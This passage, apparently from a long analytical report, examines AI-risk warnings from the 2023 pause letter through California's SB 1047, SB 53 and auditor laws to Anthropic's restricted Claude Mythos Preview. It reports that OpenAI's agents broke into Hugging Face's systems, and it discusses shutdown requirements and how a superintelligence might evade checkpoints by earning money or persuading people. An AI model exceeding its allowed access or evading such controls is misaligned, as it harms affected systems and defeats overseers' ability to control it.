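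OpenAI had a further reason to refuse. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that the letter was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would have given other companies time to catch up, including many that employed signatories. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. He announced a competing company, xAI, in July 2023. But this argument cannot explain why Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not support the pause, since a halt at GPT-4's level would have helped them too. Their reluctance fits better with a general unwillingness to let outsiders limit training. When Fortune (2023) first reported the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it.

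Signing the May statement required little, which also made the signatories' motives harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that day whether the warning was "a marketing ploy". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave up nothing by signing, so their signatures are poor evidence of whether they were sincere. The professors who signed had less commercial interest in the warning, so their signatures are a stronger reason to take the statement seriously.

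### What the letter's signatories believed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed that the press had discussed Musk at length but had hardly asked the other signatories anything. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), they sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through in-person conversations and the rest through a written questionnaire. The interviewees read and approved the passages about themselves. The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed.

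Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because on balance it matched his beliefs.

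Most did not share the fear of extinction either. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, and he wanted to deal with present dangers first. He expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. Others worried about voice-cloning fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, the loss of office jobs, or power concentrating in a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that releasing systems nobody understands was "bad engineering" and asked people to imagine railways run on the motto "move fast and break things".

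A few held views much closer to the letter's gravest warnings. James Koppel, a software specialist, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and he did not think it was safe to develop anything beyond GPT-4.

Signatories who did not expect a pause had signed mainly to draw attention to the issue. Winfield wanted to reach regulators because he thought they would bring about change, which a thousand signatures alone would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies a public justification for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably, did not mind if the moratorium failed, as long as the public became more aware of the risks and of proposals to regulate them. A senior member of OpenAI, identified by a pseudonym in Shevlane's interview, had reasoned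 similarly when he called the withholding of GPT-2 partly symbolic.

Only about a quarter of the people the students approached replied, MIT was over-represented, and everyone who took part was willing to explain why they had signed, so the study cannot show what share of the 30,000 signatories feared extinction. It does show that the number of signatures doesn't measure that fear, because people who rejected much of the letter signed it anyway. The May statement contained only one claim, so it was harder to sign while rejecting much of it. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both. He had told the students that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges does not put one up and let the public try it. People who agreed with the May statement could still disagree about whether the danger was likely or merely possible, and whether it was five years away or fifty.

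### The authors of "Stochastic Parrots" object

Some of the letter's angriest critics had warned about language models in a paper two years earlier. The letter's first footnote cited that paper, among others, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, though the paper had argued something quite different.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big. They began with the environment, citing an estimate that developing a single translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That figure included an automated search for the best design, which used far more energy than an ordinary training run. One training run of BERT, a widely used Google model, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the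 United States. They also raised a question of fairness, since people in the Maldives could lose their country to rising seas while nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi. This point does not depend on the larger figure.

The second problem was the training data. Text from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries and dominant opinions, including prejudiced ones, and a model trained on it can repeat and strengthen them. Developers were collecting so much text that nobody could say what was in it. The paper recommended that they collect only as much as they could document.

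The third was that readers see meaning where there is none. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. People usually assume that somebody meant what they are reading, so they trust fluent text too much. In 2017, Facebook's translation software rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Fluent text also helps people with bad intentions. Researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which would let extremists fill a recruiting forum with imaginary members.

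These harms come from companies building a system carelessly, or from people misusing it or trusting it too much. They can occur even if the system has no aims of its own.

The reply to the pause letter from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Timnit Gebru founded, follows from this. The four people who wrote it, published on 31 March, agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks and its view that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those parts. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do, encourages people to trust it and shifts the blame for damage from a company to its product: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

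They traced the letter to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and said the letter ignored what was already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was gathering in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work had gone into training sets and workers traumatised by filtering violent output.

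The letter addressed some ongoing harms, contrary to their claim that it addressed none. It raised propaganda and job losses, and called for liability and for ways to tell real media from synthetic. It left out the workers and the data. The Future of Life Institute replied the same day that it found present harms deeply concerning and had supported laws against them, and that work on present harms was compatible with work on future risks. In response to the charge of hype, it said it assumed that AI matching the best humans at almost any task was possible, but added that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this".

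The charge of hype depends on what the models could do. The 2021 paper's account of a system haphazardly stitching words together is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes networks that hold representations of facts and ways of solving problems. A critic can no longer dismiss a warning just by pointing out that a model predicts words. But most of the harms in the paper would be just as real if the models understood everything they wrote. The worry that talk of dangerous minds lets their makers escape blame would also remain.

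### "Too far away to worry about"

LeCun opposed the pause on other grounds, as did Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team. In an online discussion in April 2023, they argued that human-level AI was a long way off and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine before knowing how it would work. They thought governments should regulate products but not research, and that a six-month pause would delay useful work without improving safety.

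Bender and Gebru objected that the letter drew attention away from serious harm. LeCun and Ng viewed the technology more favourably and thought the feared machine did not exist. Listing all four as sceptics of existential risk can hide the fact that the two pairs would have given a regulator almost opposite advice.

Swoboda and fellow philosophers examine the "checkpoints" argument, which holds that if the danger is remote, people will have many chances to prevent it. On this view, a hostile superintelligence would need energy, chips and perhaps a fully automated economy, and people could refuse to provide them at each stage. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not simply notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he too was describing AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints are unpromising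 once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. They regard the pause letter as an attempt to use an earlier checkpoint.

The two sides could not agree on how long there was to wait, and neither could prove its forecast in 2023. LeCun and Ng were right that GPT-4 was not about to seize control. Models have improved quickly since then, which makes it harder to be confident that every serious danger is decades away. LeCun and Ng's objection was also weakest against the letter's warnings about propaganda and jobs, because those harms did not require human-level AI.

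### How talk of extinction might distract

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 paper, had already said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing problems. But the May statement gave critics something specific to object to, because the heads of three leading companies had signed it.

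*Nature* suggested that the distraction might work in two ways. Talk of an all-powerful technology encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens demands for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, so other people's problems go unheard. For each supposed effect of this kind, Swoboda and colleagues test whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention or resources from present harms. If an effect fails any of these tests, the objection fails for that effect.

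They accept the first link, because they think executives have a great deal of influence. They doubt the second, because executives have long been prominent in debates about their own industries, and many people who are not executives signed the May statement. Even the first link seems weak to them in the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature. On legislation, they point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.

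They also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive money. This is suggestive, but it cannot show how much those organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so the critics have some reason to want a test by somebody else.

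### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, carried out such a test in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

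The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included every question.

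If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms as less serious than people who read nothing do. The table gives the change in average rating that the extinction headlines produced. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

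| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
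| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their effect on views of immediate harm was small and mostly indistinguishable from chance, and in nine of the ten rows the change was upwards. The exception was the impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. We would expect such a fall if the distraction objection were right, but the third experiment, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce it.

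Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. On this evidence, a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. But the article's title is more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed for immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

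The design also limits what the experiments can show. Participants answered after a single set of headlines, whereas the public has heard about extinction for years. Because the comparison group read nothing, some of the changes might come from reading any news about AI. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score. The researchers did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, which force people to choose, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

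A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for automated benefit decisions, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for others. A regulator might follow the loudest experts even if voters' concerns never changed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) still treat the question as contested in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, because the experiments do not settle what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to trace budgets, hearings and enforcement over several years, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

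According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The Lords added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

People who want stronger rules have a different reason to doubt that talking about extinction helps. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such talk has not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The team works for advocacy and campaign groups, which have an interest in finding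 messages that work. Its finding is about motivating the public, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim that extinction talk distracts. It does suggest that the letter and the statement alarmed people less than both their organisers and their critics supposed.

### After the six months

The pause never happened. The letter had asked for a six-month halt, and only on training models above GPT-4's level. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, had counted more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. They did not all breach the letter's terms, but the count shows how quickly a scale that the letter treated as the limit of what was safe became common.

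The letter influenced discussion more than it influenced training. The Future of Life Institute reported that within days UNESCO had cited the letter in urging governments to adopt the agency's ethical principles for AI. By November, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, existential risk had also come up at the White House and in the European Parliament. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the letter, how much to the May statement, and how much to ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried.

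The six months also did not test the warning. The letter did not predict a disaster by any date, so the absence of one by autumn 2023 could not refute it. As with GPT-2, supporters had described a danger without saying what evidence would show they were wrong.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its pause letter with a shorter and much more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. By August 2026 the institute reported 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

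The new demand has no end date, but it interferes less with a company's everyday work. The pause letter set its limit at an existing model, so anyone training a larger one would have exceeded it. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence that the 2025 statement concerns, so a company can keep training improved models and maintain that each one falls short of it.

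## California's SB 1047 and the charge that warnings serve the large companies, 2024 to 2026

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement had any legal force. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill that would have turned some of the same concerns into law. California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message (2024). Executives who had warned of catastrophe now had to say whether they would accept specific rules meant to prevent it. Their answers make the regulatory capture objection easier to test than it was in 2023, when they had only signed a one-sentence statement.

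### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, while the cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

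The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

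The definition therefore took in both misuse and loss of control. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm or help someone cause one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released it.

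From 2026 every developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have given legal protection to employees who told the state about dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, not counting any damages.

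A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model. One of its nine seats would have gone to someone from the AI industry, but members would have been barred from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

Most of the participants set out their positions in letters. OpenAI (2024) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener. Newsom received the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) a day apart, the Chamber's first. Anthropic's position appears in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), and Elon Musk's position appears in JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

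| Who | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support | The benefits probably outweighed the costs, though some parts remained "concerning or ambiguous" |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Support | Governments should regulate AI like any other product that may endanger the public |
| Former OpenAI employees | Support | Companies racing to build AI smarter than humans may enable cyberattacks or biological weapons |
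| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | Support | The bill was the minimum needed for effective regulation |
| OpenAI | Opposition | The federal government should regulate frontier models; a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent away |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition | The bill would burden start-ups and open-source developers, and existing law already prohibited the worst harms |
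| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposition | The rules were premature and would duplicate federal work |
| Fei-Fei Li, AI researcher and entrepreneur | Opposition | The bill would hurt open-source development and academic research |

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the letter objected to a state attorney general and a state board handling national security but did not argue that the tests, the audits or the shutdown requirement were unreasonable in themselves. OpenAI preferred federal agencies, with which it already had voluntary commitments. It had a respectable argument, because those agencies know more about nuclear and biological weapons than California does. But Congress had passed no equivalent law, so the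 practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rules.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

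These thresholds also kept small developers out of the bill, so a law based on Newsom's reasoning might have covered more of them.

### What regulatory capture predicts

Critics who raise this objection accuse leading companies both of wanting rules to burden their rivals and of wanting to write the rules themselves. These two accusations predict different behaviour.

A rule can exclude smaller rivals because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose lawyers, tests and audits cost every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. The larger company gains overall if it earns more than $5 million from the smaller one's difficulties. Leading companies that want to exclude rivals should therefore favour expensive rules, low thresholds and few exemptions. A rule that applies only to the leading companies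 gives them no such advantage, because start-ups pay nothing to comply.

A company that wants influence over its own supervision does not need to burden anyone else. It would probably support duties that it can largely define itself, prefer officials it already works with, and seek a say in who inspects it and what the inspectors publish. It would probably resist a regulator that can choose the inspectors or stop a release. As with the publicity objection, proving either motive would not show that the warning is false.

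### Did the companies want to exclude rivals?

In a letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech", because large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups must pay expensive outside counsel. Yet the firm also reported in the letter that nearly every major developer and investor had objected to the bill, which would be surprising if the bill greatly favoured the largest companies.

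The thresholds of $100 million and $10 million would also have exempted most small start-ups, as Wiener stressed. Andreessen Horowitz answered that start-ups often spent more than $100 million on training, and that several it had invested in had raised well over that amount. Those firms might have come under the bill, but a company that can spend $100 million on one model is not the kind of small firm that the word "start-up" suggests.

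Some of the firm's other arguments were weaker. It cited three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. Those were complete training runs, but the bill applied that figure to further training of a model already covered. The firm also feared that the law would cover anyone who altered a covered model, but under the version that passed, only someone who exceeded the computing and cost thresholds counted as a developer. The legislature amended the bill after the firm's letter, and the final text no longer contained the threat of prosecution for perjury that the firm had attacked.

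Andreessen Horowitz had money at stake too, with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Critics who accuse AI companies of self-interest should be equally suspicious of investors who oppose regulation, though the firm's financial interest doesn't refute its argument.

OpenAI's opposition is the clearest evidence against the theory that large companies wanted SB 1047 to shut out smaller competitors. OpenAI was the best-known AI developer, could afford to comply, and would have gained if the bill had badly hurt those competitors. Anthropic's lukewarm approval fits the theory slightly better, but a company trying to shut out start-ups would have had reason to demand lower thresholds for coverage. SB 1047 might still have hurt some smaller companies, even if nobody intended it to.

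### SB 53 and the quarrel between Sacks and Clark

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. It relies on disclosure and omits SB 1047's compulsory annual audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

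In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code and had also committed to working with the federal agency, so the proposal would have let it meet California's requirements through arrangements it had already chosen.

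Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. A company that wanted regulation to shut out smaller developers would be expected to ask for the opposite. The request to replace state requirements with other frameworks fits the theory of influence much better, although companies also commonly want to avoid duplicate paperwork.

In October 2025 the accusation of regulatory capture came from the White House. Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team during the GPT-2 affair and then co-founded Anthropic, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people facing AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought people who looked closely at AI would find real creatures that their makers did not fully understand.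 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a public statement a week later. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly, and that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

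The exemption answers the part of Sacks's charge about start-ups well, but it does less to answer the suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules that suited it. The company had published its own safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring such frameworks added little to what it was already doing, while imposing a new duty on any large competitor that had been less open. Sacks's claim would be stronger if he could point to a rule that Anthropic had sought and that small companies had to obey. He still dismisses calls for a slowdown and blames them on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

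### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to improve their security and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology and committees. He added that the protections might also be necessary. His warning applies only if the rules eventually reach companies below SB 53's revenue threshold. A stronger argument is that OpenAI would gain an advantage over competitors its own size. OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost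 and delays", and a law would oblige those competitors to bear similar costs. But a company that takes expensive precautions has this reason to want its competitors to take them too, even if it cares only about safety.

On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for binding national requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the call with the rogue agents and concern that AI could speed up its own development. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and clear rules for reporting incidents. These would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups or small developers. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent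 jump in capabilities.

His post also lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which is hard to reconcile with its lobbying in 2025. The new position may be sincere, because the Hugging Face attack gave the company a good reason to reconsider. Given the change, though, the bills OpenAI helps to pass are better evidence of its position than its statements in favour of regulation.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, suggested to the Associated Press that companies could exclude rivals without any law. If investors and suppliers of computing power come to see the largest laboratories as the safest bet, smaller ones will struggle to raise money. This would be a result of advertising. Rolfes was making a forecast and did not present evidence that this had happened.

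### Who chooses the auditors?

Newsom signed two bills that OpenAI had endorsed, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day the company published its appeal. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate auditors. They do not require anyone to undergo an audit, despite the CBS headline.

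AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may check whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or accept a job where a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. SB 813 lets the state give a higher credential to "independent verification organisations". In a lawsuit over harm from a company's model, a court may consider such an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

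The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It said California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward and to study stricter measures, including auditors stationed inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch".

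The verification organisations resemble a model that the nonprofit Fathom promotes, in which a government decides what level of safety it wants, and licensed private bodies work out the technical criteria and check the companies that volunteer. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Clark of Anthropic and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described a similar idea in 2023. Scholl compares the model to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go elsewhere if an agency refused to give the highest grade. The agencies had government approval, but they would have lost customers immediately by being strict, while the penalty for being lenient was years away. California's rules on conflicts of interest reduce this danger but do not remove it, because a company can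 still choose among the approved auditors or do without one.

Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests advanced models. He told the Associated Press (AP) that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the government body equipped to provide it. The AP reported that they were instead promising to create their own auditing criteria and pick their own evaluators. Stosz also asked whether evaluators working inside the companies could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. He now works at Transluce, an evaluation laboratory that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he knows the problem firsthand but also has a professional interest in how the companies solve it.

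The criticism goes too far as a description of OpenAI's stated policy, since Lehane wrote that he would prefer Congress to require independent assessments and federal policymakers to set the standards for assessors. It describes much better what the companies have done while no such law exists. The accord they signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company and will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the laboratory they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting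 and funding are unsettled, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

The companies also want a say in what evaluators publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (Russian for "Control instead of safety"), relaying a Reuters report, says that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, although the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential information. It also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack before publication, but the researchers said their main findings remained. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship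 between evaluators and companies as lopsided, since evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they negotiate.

The evidence from 2024 to 2026 gives little support to the claim that leading companies use warnings to shut out start-ups. OpenAI opposed the most demanding bill, and the laws and proposals that it and Anthropic later supported spared small developers. The evidence gives considerably more support to the claim that the companies seek influence over their own supervision, though OpenAI's call for mandatory federal rules is an exception if it leads to a law. Their response to a bill that let a federal agency choose the auditors, and let the auditors publish without a company's approval, would show how willing OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up that influence.

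## Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It feared that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a restricted release to people who defend such systems. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would use the model to look for weaknesses in important software, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

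Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and a report on the project within 90 days. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to build equally skilled models soon, so the restriction could only give defenders a head start. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this warning concerned an ability that outsiders could test immediately, if Anthropic gave them access.

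Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger crash a machine, steal data or take control. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. Once the developers know about it, they can write a correction, or patch, for users to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability the developers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, so finding them and exploiting them are different skills, and much of the argument about Mythos Preview depends on this difference.

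### Thousands of flaws, most of them secret

Anthropic claimed that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment.

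Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers started the models from roughly 7,000 points in the code and graded the results on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten programs, all fully patched. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

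They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This matters more for misuse risk than the number of flaws does, because a model that helps non-experts creates more capable attackers than one that only helps experts. However, this is an anecdote, and the engineers worked at the company that built the model.

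Anthropic's best-known examples were old flaws that people had repeatedly missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Finding the FFmpeg flaw is evidence that the model is thorough, but weak evidence that it is dangerous, because Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be difficult to exploit. Anthropic left that qualification out of its shorter announcement.

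Outsiders could inspect very few of the flaws, because more than 99% had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Instead of the details, they published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can work out the document from it. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company already had that text in April. Until then, readers cannot learn whether a particular flaw was serious.

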